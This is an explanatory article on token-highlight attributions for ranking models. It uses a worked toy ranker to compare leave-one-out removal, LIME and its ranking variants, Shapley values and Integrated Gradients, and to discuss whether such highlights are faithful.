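# Token highlights as explanations of ranking models, and whether they are faithful

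## What a ranking model computes and what a highlight says about it

A ranking model, or ranker, gives each text in a set a score and sorts the texts by score. Search engines use rankers to order web pages, and developers of language models use them to order candidate answers. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, either a word or a piece of a word. Token highlights are a common way of explaining a ranker's score. They colour the words of a text according to how much each one raised or lowered the score. Researchers have devised many ways to compute the colours, and they disagree about which, if any, show what the ranker did.

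Each search result usually includes a short extract with the query words in bold. A program can produce this simpler kind of highlight by matching strings, without running the ranker, so unlike a highlight that explains a score, it carries no information about why the page came first.

### From text to score

*Autoregressive Ranking* (Rozonoyer, You and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring-based ranker as a function f(q, d) that takes a query q and a document d and returns one number. Sorting the documents by that number, highest first, gives the ranking. Rankers compute the number from the two texts in different ways, and these differences matter when tracing it back to words.

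BM25, a formula from 1994, is still the starting point of many search systems. It counts only exact matches, so a word adds to the score only if it occurs in both the query and the document. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give the contribution of one matching word as

log[(N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)] × [tf × (k₁ + 1)] / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × l / L)]

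and the document's score is the sum of these contributions. N is the number of documents in the collection and df the number that contain the word, so the first factor favours rare words. In a collection of a million documents, it is 6.9 for a word that occurs in 1,000 of them and 2.2 for a word that occurs in 100,000. In the second factor, tf is the number of times the word occurs in this document, l is the document's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants that the operator chooses. This factor flattens out. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence and 1.57 for three, and it never reaches 2.2 however often the author repeats the word.

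A BM25 score is a sum with one entry per matching word, so the entries can serve as the highlight and explain the score almost completely. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, note that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable. However, deleting any word shortens the document, which slightly raises the contributions of the matching words that remain. A word that matches nothing in the query therefore slightly lowers the score, even though it has no entry in the sum.

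BM25 matches the exact words in a query, so it can miss relevant documents that use different words for the same thing. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a searcher wants a "tragic love story" but Shakespeare wrote about "star-crossed lovers". Neural rankers can match phrases like these, but it is harder to see how they arrive at their scores.

A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, built an early one on BERT, a language model from Google. They used BM25 to select a thousand candidate passages per query. They then joined the query and each passage into one input of at most 512 tokens, ran BERT over it, and passed the resulting summary vector through one more layer to get a probability that the passage is relevant. The model scored each passage separately, and the passages were ranked by probability. On MS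 MARCO, a collection of real search queries with human relevance labels, BM25 alone scored 16.7 on a measure that runs to 100 and rewards placing the first relevant passage near the top. The larger BERT model scored 36.5. Inside BERT, every token of the query can affect every token of the passage, so no single step of the computation gives the contribution of one word.

Running a cross-encoder over millions of documents is too slow, so search systems often run a dual encoder first. A dual encoder turns the query and the document into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and scores the pair by how close the vectors are. Because the document vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute them in advance. Rozonoyer and colleagues prove that a dual encoder that scores by distance needs vectors of at least ln(k!) / (2 ln k) dimensions to produce every possible order of k documents.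 This is 428 dimensions for 1,000 documents, and it grows roughly in proportion to k. Isolating one word's influence is also hard with a dual encoder, because it combines all the document's words into one vector before the query comes in.

A reward model is a ranker with a prompt in place of the query and answers in place of the documents. It learns from examples of which answers people or other models preferred, and it returns one number for a prompt and an answer. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and passes if the one correct answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would pass a quarter of the time. Developers use reward model scores to train language models and to choose among finished answers. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, for example, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) sampled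 16 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

Some ranking methods give a language model a list of numbered passages and ask it to return the numbers in order of relevance. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these among the 22 methods it compares. The output is an order with no score for any single text, and it can change if the passages are listed in a different order. Attributions explain a number, so anyone who wants to highlight such a ranking must first construct a number, for example from a text's position in the returned order.

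### A toy ranker

Real neural rankers are too large to check by hand, so this example uses a toy ranker with the query "rail strike". It adds 1 to a text's score if the text contains "rail", 2 if it contains "strike", and another 2 if it contains both. It subtracts 1 if the text contains both "strike" and "ends", perhaps because people who search for a strike want one that is still on. Other words and word order don't affect the score.

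Text A, "rail strike ends", scores 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4. Text B, "rail timetable", scores 1, so A ranks above B. The table gives the score of text A for every subset of its words.

| Words of text A that remain | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| rail | 1 |
| strike | 2 |
| ends | 0 |
| rail, strike | 5 |
| rail, ends | 1 |
| strike, ends | 1 |
| rail, strike, ends (all) | 4 |

These eight rows fully describe how the ranker treats the words of text A. No one could compute such a table for a cross-encoder and an ordinary passage, because a text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ subsets.

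### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise questions

Saha and colleagues distinguish pointwise questions about a ranking (why did this document get this score for this query?) from pairwise ones (why does this document rank above that one?) and listwise ones (what single account covers the order of the top results?). The same words also describe rankers. For example, a pairwise ranker compares texts two at a time. The two uses are independent, so one can ask a pairwise question about a ranker that scores each text on its own.

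The explanation of why text A scores 4 can differ from the explanation of why A beats B. "Rail" is part of the first explanation, but it matters much less to the second because both texts contain it and get a point for it. A's lead of 3 points comes from "strike", which adds 2 points plus a bonus of 2 for appearing with "rail", minus the 1 point lost to "ends".

*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic example. For the query "can you do yoga from a chair", the top five results score 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. A pointwise highlight of the first result accounts for its score of 9.37, but its lead over the second result is only 0.03. The highlight could explain the score well and still do little to explain the order, which is what the searcher sees.

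### Attributions and their sign

The colours in a highlight represent numbers called attributions. An attribution method gives each token in a text a number for its part in the score. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, explains the sign of an attribution in terms of removal. Removing a token with a positive attribution should lower the model's output, and removing one with a negative attribution should raise it. In text A, deleting "strike" lowers the score from 4 to 1, so its attribution should be positive. Deleting "ends" raises the score from 4 to 5, so its attribution should be negative. Deleting "timetable" from text B doesn't change the score, so its attribution should be zero.

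Words that lower a document's score are easy to overlook, because people tend to read a highlight as a list of reasons in favour. Even BM25 can produce them. In the formula above, the first factor is negative for a query word that occurs in more than half of the documents in the collection, so matching that word lowers a document's score.

Some methods return only the size of a token's influence and drop the sign. The Google toolkit shows these unsigned attributions in shades of purple, and signed ones on a scale from red (negative) to green (positive). In a purple highlight of text A, "ends" would look less influential than "strike", but a reader could not tell that it had counted against the text. Other highlights drop the size as well and only mark each word as selected or not. Anand and colleagues call these hard masks, and call those with graded numbers soft masks. Hard masks are practical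 for long documents because few people can make sense of hundreds of faintly tinted words.

### What a highlight leaves out

A highlight applies to one text and one query. "Ends" lowers the score of text A but has no effect on the score of the text "rail ends". Someone who had seen only text A might conclude that the ranker penalises the word, but that would be wrong for the two of the four cases in the table that don't contain "strike".

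A highlight also gives each word a number without showing how the words combine. "Rail" by itself is worth 1, but deleting it from text A lowers the score by 3, because the bonus for the pair is lost too. Both figures are correct, but a single shade of green cannot show both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example. The model has to match "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County" across a claim and its evidence, and colouring "USA" and "California" separately does not show the match. Some methods score pairs of tokens instead, but 100 tokens make 4,950 pairs, which is a lot to show a reader. Leaving out how words combine is probably more serious for rankers than for many other models, because a ranker's main job is to match a query against a document.

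A highlight also cannot colour a word that is missing from the text. Text B ranks below text A because it lacks "strike", but a highlight of B can colour only "rail" and "timetable". If "strike" were added, B would score 5 and overtake A.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study the same gap in image classifiers. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of features that belong to other breeds. An attribution method applied to a photograph of a setter cannot show this, because those features are not in the photograph. They therefore compute attributions for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where those features are present and receive negative scores. The same method works for the toy ranker. The text "rail strike" ranks above text A only because it lacks "ends", and only a highlight of text A can show this.

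In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) search directly for missing words that would raise a passage's rank. They took 500 pairs of a query and a passage ranked outside the top ten, and used an algorithm to choose words to add. The best version of the algorithm improved the passage's rank in 69% of cases for BM25 and 82% for MonoT5, a neural ranker that reads query and passage together. Adding only the query words that the passage lacked worked in 50% and 52% of cases, respectively. For MonoT5, however, the algorithm added about 13 words on average, and simply borrowing words from the top-ranked passages worked 75% of the time. The method is still able to find words whose addition would raise the rank, which a highlight cannot do because it marks only words already in the passage.

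### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can be accurate without being complete, and it can also look convincing when it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output.

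Suppose a tool coloured "rail" and "strike" green wherever they occurred. Most readers would find the highlights convincing because those are the words of the query, even if the ranker were actually sorting texts by length. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing of the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting like a court, where a judge takes it as the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

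They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right for large neural models, but it does not rule out experiments on rankers that somebody already understands.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs, which a critic can nearly always find. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a region of inputs. In their analysis, heat-maps rest on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, which they describe without endorsing. The toy ranker satisfies this assumption on text B, where "rail" adds 1 and "timetable" adds 0 whatever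 else is present, but violates it on text A. The same highlighting method could therefore be entirely faithful on text B and only roughly faithful on text A.

The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because, as Sun points out, nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely instead on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Which test seems right depends on what one thinks a true explanation is, and there are four main views. The first is that a word matters if changing it changes the score, so "ends" counts against text A because the score rises to 5 without it. The second is that the score of 4 is a total to divide among the three words by rules fixed in advance. Supporters of the third would rather build rankers whose highlights are exact, as BM25's very nearly are, than explain opaque ones afterwards. The fourth is that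 the explanation lies in the steps inside the model that lead from the words to the score.

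## First view: a word matters if changing it changes the score

On the first view, anyone who can run the ranker can check a word's attribution by deleting the word and scoring the text again. This doesn't require the ranker's parameters, its training data or a theory of how it works, so the same check works for BM25, a cross-encoder, and a reward model available only as an online service.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call methods of this kind model-agnostic. They argue that people can use them to compare very different models on the same terms, and to explain models that nobody has built yet. The best practical argument for the view is probably that these methods suit outside auditors, who only need to query the model. A developer who explains its own model could choose the altered texts to hide bad behaviour, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025)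 point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing the texts itself.

### Removing one word at a time

The simplest method deletes each word in turn and records how far the score falls. The attribution of a word is f(q, d) minus f(q, d without the word), so a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the ranker.

For text A, this gives "rail" 3, "strike" 3 and "ends" −1. These add up to 5, but the score is 4. The bonus of 2 for having both "rail" and "strike" is lost when either word is removed, so it counts twice. The penalty of 1 for having both "strike" and "ends" also counts twice. This doesn't seem to be a flaw in the view, since each number measures only the effect of removing one word alone. But a reader who takes the colours of a highlight for shares of the score will be misled.

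Repetition is a worse problem. The text "rail strike rail" scores 5, and it still scores 5 after deleting either "rail", so both get an attribution of zero. Deleting both would lower the score to 2. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with a procedure that removes features one by one, which did badly on decision trees because changing a single feature often had no effect.

*Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao et al., 2019) tested single-word removal on 100 queries sampled from MS MARCO. For each query-passage pair, it deleted one random word from the passage, excluding common words such as "the", and compared the scores before and after. With a BERT cross-encoder, most deletions hardly changed the score, but a few dropped it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Many of these influential words were query words or close paraphrases of them. For "What is a macchiato coffee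 drink", they were "macchiato" and "coffee". With Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker, deleting a single word often changed the score a little but rarely changed it dramatically, and the most influential words for the same query were "visible mark".

This contrast may come partly from the scale, because the BERT ranker's scores are probabilities, which barely change near 0 and 1. If the raw number behind a probability (the logit) fell from 10 to 5, the probability would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Highlights computed from logits could therefore colour many words that highlights computed from probabilities leave blank.

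The view also doesn't specify what a word should be changed to. Deleting a word shortens the text, and many rankers, including BM25, respond to length. Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, therefore replace each removed word with a term outside the ranker's vocabulary. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but lets any token in the vocabulary fill it, and compares how probable the model's response is when the actual token is given and when it isn't. The toy ranker gives the same attributions for text A whether words are deleted or replaced, as long as the replacements aren't "rail", "strike" or "ends", but a real ranker's attributions may differ.

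Removing or replacing tokens is also slow on long texts because each measurement takes a full run of the model. *RIFT* (2026) estimates a token's influence from a language model's attention weights in a few milliseconds per prompt, but it still checks its estimates against measured replacement effects.

### LIME

Single-word removal never tests what happens when two words go together. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes words in groups. It has four steps:

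1. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts the scores from which words are present.

The surrogate is usually linear: g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit chooses the values of w that minimise

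Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's score for the altered copy, D is the distance between the copy and the original text x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. LIME also limits the number of words with nonzero coefficients to keep the explanation readable.

Text A has only eight possible copies, so the fit can use all of them. With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average score of the four copies that contain it minus the average of the four that don't. For "rail" this is 2.75 − 0.75 = 2. "Strike" gets 2.5, "ends" gets −0.5, and the intercept w₀ is −0.25. For "rail strike", the surrogate predicts −0.25 + 2 + 2.5 = 4.25, but the true score is 5. The surrogate is off by 0.75 on four copies, including this one, and by 0.25 on the other four. No straight-line formula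 could do better overall, because the ranker gives points for pairs of words, which the surrogate cannot do.

The weights also affect the result. Suppose they fall off so steeply that only text A and the three copies missing one word affect the fit. The fit then gives 3, 3 and −1, the same as single-word removal. Changing σ can therefore move LIME's value for "strike" from 2.5 to 3 while the ranker and the text stay the same. LIME explains the ranker's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the text, and the user must choose the size of that neighbourhood.

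A longer text has too many possible copies to score, so LIME scores only a sample of them, and a second run can give a different highlight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users of LIME tend to overlook.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that were simple enough to read and built to use at most ten words for any text. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these classifiers used. The researchers also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

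They also acknowledged that LIME can fail when the model is far from linear even close to the text, because there may then be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. For text A with equal weights, the surrogate accounts for 89% of the variation in the eight scores.

### Fitting LIME to rankers

Singh and Anand (2019), in *EXS*, built a search system with an "Explain" button next to each result. They treated LIME as a method for classifiers, which output probabilities, so they needed to turn a ranker's score into a probability that the text is relevant. EXS offers three conversions:

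- **Top-k binary.** The probability is 1 if the altered text scores higher than the text at rank k, and 0 otherwise.
- **Score-based.** The probability is the altered text's score divided by the score of the top result, with a maximum of 1.
- **Rank-based.** The probability is 1 − r/k, where r is the rank that the altered text would have. It is 0 if the altered text doesn't beat the text at rank k.

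Each conversion loses some information. Suppose text A is the top result and deleting "ends" raises its score from 4 to 5. The score-based probability is already at its maximum, so the deletion seems to do nothing. Ranks have the same defect, because an item in first place cannot move up. *TRIVEA* (2023), a visual tool for explaining rankers, fits LIME to scores for this reason.

The binary conversion does help explain why one text ranks above another. EXS sets the threshold at the lower text's score. In the toy example, text B scores 1, and only three copies of text A score higher: "strike", "rail strike" and the full text. An equally weighted linear fit to these yes-or-no labels gives "strike" 0.75, "rail" 0.25 and "ends" −0.25. "Rail" counts for much less here than in the explanation of A's score, as it should.

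EXS shows its results as a bar chart, with green bars for words that count towards relevance and red bars for words that count against it. Singh and Anand demonstrated it with the query "Rail Strikes", a collection of Associated Press articles and a neural ranker called DRMM. Each explanation used 2,000 altered copies. For the top article, "unrest" and "walkouts" had green bars and "jimmy" had a red one. When they compared the article with a lower-ranked one, "railway" and "union" accounted for its higher rank. The software gives green words negative coefficients, so anyone who doesn't know this will read the raw numbers backwards.

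LIME can fit any number, so the scores didn't have to be converted to probabilities. LIRME, which Verma and Ganguly published in the same year, fits the ranker's scores directly. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) gives LIRME's objective as LIME's weighted squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unimportant words to zero. Fitting the scores directly keeps the difference between a score of 4 and a score of 5, so "ends" gets its full negative value.

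No one had shown that these highlights were right. The case for EXS rested on the "Rail Strikes" example, in which the words look sensible. Singh and Anand did not report how well the surrogate fitted the ranker, although Ribeiro and colleagues had recommended doing so three years earlier. Other researchers later found that explanations built from EXS had only modest success in reproducing a BERT ranker's order. Verma and Ganguly tested whether LIRME gave high weights to relevant words, but they identified those words with a simple statistical model of relevant documents, which Saha and colleagues call perhaps LIRME's biggest flaw. A ranker may rely on other words, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Anand and colleagues found that a surprising number of papers on explaining search claimed interpretability on anecdotal evidence alone.

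Another example, however, suggests that EXS can be unstable. In *ir_explain*, a software library that includes EXS and LIRME, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied EXS to a passage about daily life in Thailand, then ran it again after a few small edits, such as changing "several persons" to "multiple persons". Only three of the ten words in the first explanation appeared in the second, and "important" went from positive to negative. The ranker may have reacted to the edits, but random sampling seems a likelier cause of at least some of the change. As they acknowledge, one example doesn't prove that EXS is unstable in general.

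### Explaining a whole list

A searcher who wants to know why ten results appear in a particular order would have to work out the answer from ten separate highlights. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) reports early experiments in which the words that explained single documents could not reliably reconstruct the order of the list.

Rank-LIME produces one set of word weights for the whole list. It changes the word counts in the query and all the documents, has the ranker sort the altered list, and fits a linear surrogate to reproduce the resulting order. It differs from LIME in two main ways. First, LIME changes words independently, but words such as "rail" and "train" tend to occur together, so Rank-LIME learns from 1,000 training documents which counts vary together and changes them accordingly. Second, Rank-LIME fits its surrogate using smooth approximations of ranking measures.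 The natural way to compare two orderings is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they agree on every pair of items and −1 if they disagree on every pair, but tau jumps as items swap places, and the usual fitting methods need a smooth function. Even with these changes, the surrogate reproduced the order of a BERT ranker only moderately well.

An ordering also gives less information about the words than scores do. A linear surrogate ranks text A above text B whenever the weights of "strike" and "ends" together exceed the weight of "timetable". The weight of "rail" could be anything, because the word appears in both texts and its weight cancels out. Longer lists narrow the range of possible weights, but a surrogate could still get the order right by giving weight to the wrong words.

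Singh and Anand's 2018 method, intent modelling, explains a neural ranker's results by finding up to ten words to add to the query so that a simple, readable ranker puts the documents in nearly the same order. The added words are meant to show how the neural ranker interpreted the query. For "fidel castro", the words added to explain the neural ranker DRMM included "medical" and "intestine", and "intestine" explained why the second result ranked above the fifth. Because the added words describe the whole list, the method can reveal a preference for words that a particular document lacks.

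The method was tested on rankers that secretly add ten known words to each query, so the words it returned could be checked. When it only had to reproduce the order of the top ten documents, it did so almost perfectly (tau of 0.96), but only 13% of the words it returned were correct. For the query "atypical squamous cells", it returned "clear", "different" and "damage". When it also had to correctly order pairs of documents sampled from further down the list, 58% of the words were correct, although tau for the top ten fell to 0.50. A close fit to the results a user sees is therefore poor evidence that the explanation has found the right words.

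In another version, Singh and Anand let the method see the ranker's scores and kept only candidate words whose removal lowered a document's score or whose addition raised it. This raised the share of correct words to 87%, and the remaining errors occurred because the correct words were never among the candidates. This is good evidence for the first view, but only on simple rankers that treat words independently. On DESM, a neural ranker, the best result was 55%.

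### Models that return only text

All these methods except Rank-LIME and the basic version of intent modelling need a score for each altered text, but many language models return only words. MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, turns the output into a number with a function they call a scalarizer. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log probability of the original output given the altered input. Otherwise, the scalarizer measures how similar the new output is to the original. A word then matters if the model's answer changes a lot without it.

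The choice of scalarizer affects the attributions. In a test on summaries of news articles, attributions from text similarity correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with attributions from log probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities when available.

MExGen also reduces the number of model runs. It first removes whole sentences, then breaks only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, removes just a few units at a time and uses about five or ten altered texts per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands by default. To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the units that each one ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. When Llama-3 answered questions about short passages, C-LIME scored 56.4, only slightly more than plain one-at-a-time removal (54.9), while an existing tool, PartitionSHAP, scored 38.5.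 They also asked models to rank the parts of the input themselves. DeepSeek-V3 came close to C-LIME on one set of news articles (13.5 against 14.1), but the smaller Granite-3.3 scored only about half as much as C-LIME when log probabilities were used. Because the test itself removes units, it favors methods that work by removal, so these results are better for comparing such methods with each other than for supporting the view.

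Language models that rank passages don't always need a scalarizer. Some read one passage at a time and score it from the logits of words such as "Yes" and "No", as *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Single-word removal and LIME work on these models just as they do on a cross-encoder. Others read all the passages in one prompt and write out an order, but even these may provide usable scores. In *DecisionRank* (2026), the model reads 100 passages labelled with letters, and the logits of the labels at the first position of its answer serve as the 100 scores. One could delete a word and see how these logits change. But because the model reads the passages together, deleting a word from one passage may change the scores of all the others, so a full explanation of one passage's score would have to include words from the other passages.

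If the ranker returns only the order of the passages, most single-word deletions will probably leave a passage's position unchanged, so a highlight computed from positions will be mostly blank.

Large models take a lot of compute to run, so researchers tend to use fewer altered texts and larger units. *Jevidence* (2026) applies LIME to models that answer questions about a document, with a limit of 32 altered documents per question, which is far too few to estimate separate effects for hundreds of words. *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with fluent replacements to avoid unnatural inputs and beats ordinary LIME on three benchmarks, but it still requires a model run for every altered text.

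Several recent projects remove whole passages instead and use the results for ranking. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) removes random sets of passages from a language model's input, fits a linear surrogate to the change in its output, and ranks the passages by their coefficients. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) applies C-LIME to the ten passages retrieved for each legal question, then trains a cross-encoder to predict the attributions, so it can rank new passages without removing any. This ranker's score has an unusually clear meaning because it estimates how much a passage would affect the answer. But it doesn't show which words in the passage led to that estimate. Finding them by the same method would require removing words from the passage and scoring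 it again.

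## Second view: the score should be divided among the words by fixed rules

Removing words one at a time gives the words of text A attributions that add up to 5, although the score is 4, and gives neither "rail" in "rail strike rail" any credit. Both results occur because the effect of removing a word depends on which other words are present. The second view treats them as errors in dividing the score. It holds that the score is a total to be divided among the words, and that the rules for dividing it should be settled before anyone looks at a particular ranker or text.

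Another argument for starting from rules is practical. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) looked for an experiment that would show which attribution method was best. Every experiment they could think of failed to separate the effects of a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model and the altered input. For example, a score may fall after a deletion because the network was not trained on texts like the altered one. They therefore wrote down requirements, called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

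### From axioms to Shapley values

The best-known rules come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the gains of a group among its members when the gains depend on who takes part. For a highlight, the members are the words, and the value v(S) is the ranker's score when only the words in the set S remain. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses four axioms:

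- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the value of the full text minus the value of the empty text.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the value gets zero.
- Anonymity: only a word's effects on the value count, so two words with the same effects get the same attribution.
- Linearity: if one value is the sum of two others, a word's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

Only one division satisfies all four rules, and the toy ranker shows why. Its score for text A is a sum of four parts, and by linearity each part can be divided separately. The point for "rail" must go entirely to "rail", because the other words have no effect on it. The bonus of 2 for the pair must be split equally between "rail" and "strike", because neither word produces it alone. The same goes for the penalty.

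| Part of the score | Rail | Strike | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for "rail" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for "strike" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 for "rail" with "strike" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for "strike" with "ends" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attribution | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The attributions add up to 4, as they should. The general proof works the same way, because any table of scores is a sum of parts like these. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives the same division from a somewhat different list of axioms.

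The result is the Shapley value. For word i in a text of n words, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a word's average contribution when the words join the text one at a time in random order. "Rail" adds 1 if it joins before "strike" and 3 if it joins after, and each happens in half of the orders, so its average is 2. In "rail strike rail", each "rail" now gets about 0.83 and "strike" gets 3.33, which add up to 5.

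Averaging gives "rail" a share of 2, but adding the word to a version of text A, or removing it, changes the score by either 1 or 3. Single-word removal is therefore better for predicting what will happen if an author cuts the word. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that Shapley values match most people's idea of importance when a model adds up separate contributions, but can be uninformative when it doesn't. In the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets the same share of the output, whatever its value. This objection seems serious for anyone who wants to use a highlight to change a score, but much weaker for anyone who only wants to account for the score.

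Computing Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the words, which is infeasible for an ordinary passage. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does. LIME lets the user choose how quickly the weights fall off, but KernelSHAP gives a subset with k of the n words the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model's scores for both exactly. When the surrogate is fitted to all subsets with these weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

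LIME with equal weights also gave 2, 2.5 and −0.5 for text A, but only because the toy ranker has no bonus for more than two words together. If it added 3 when all three words were present, each word's Shapley value would rise by 1, while its coefficient in the equally weighted LIME fit would rise by 0.75.

The axioms also don't specify how to compute v(S), which depends on what replaces the missing words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several options, such as using a fixed reference text, averaging over replacements drawn from other data, and averaging over only the replacements that fit the remaining words. The two averages are equal only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a highlight should state the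 ones behind it.

### Gradients and why they saturate

Using gradients to get attributions from a neural ranker takes less computation than removing words. The ranker first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as those numbers change. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every token at once, whereas removal needs a separate run for each word. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives each token a single signed number.

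To try this on the toy ranker, let r, s and e be the amounts of "rail", "strike" and "ends" in the text, each from 0 to 1. The score is r + 2s + 2rs − se. At text A, where all three are 1, the gradient is 1 + 2s = 3 for "rail", 2 + 2r − e = 3 for "strike" and −s = −1 for "ends". Single-word removal gives the same numbers, with the same double counting.

Gradients can also give no credit to an input that determines the output, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for raising the output to 1. Rankers that output probabilities are prone to saturation because probabilities barely change near 0 and 1, so a gradient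 highlight could be almost blank for the passage the ranker scores highest.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, measures the gradient all the way from a baseline to the real input instead of only at the end. The baseline x′ is an input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

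where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole output.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in score between the baseline and the real input. This property is called completeness and corresponds to Shapley's efficiency. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. It also lets developers check the arithmetic, since in practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise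 developers to add steps if the error is larger.

For text A, with all three amounts rising together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 2 for "rail", 2.5 for "strike" and −0.5 for "ends". These are the Shapley values again, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their real values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller at every point on the path. The Shapley value gives each input half. They concede that the choice between these answers is "somewhat subjective", even though their case rests on axioms.

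The uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients covers only methods that use a single path from the baseline to the input. Each path defines a different method. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, and it is the only one of these methods that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The Shapley value averages over many paths, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

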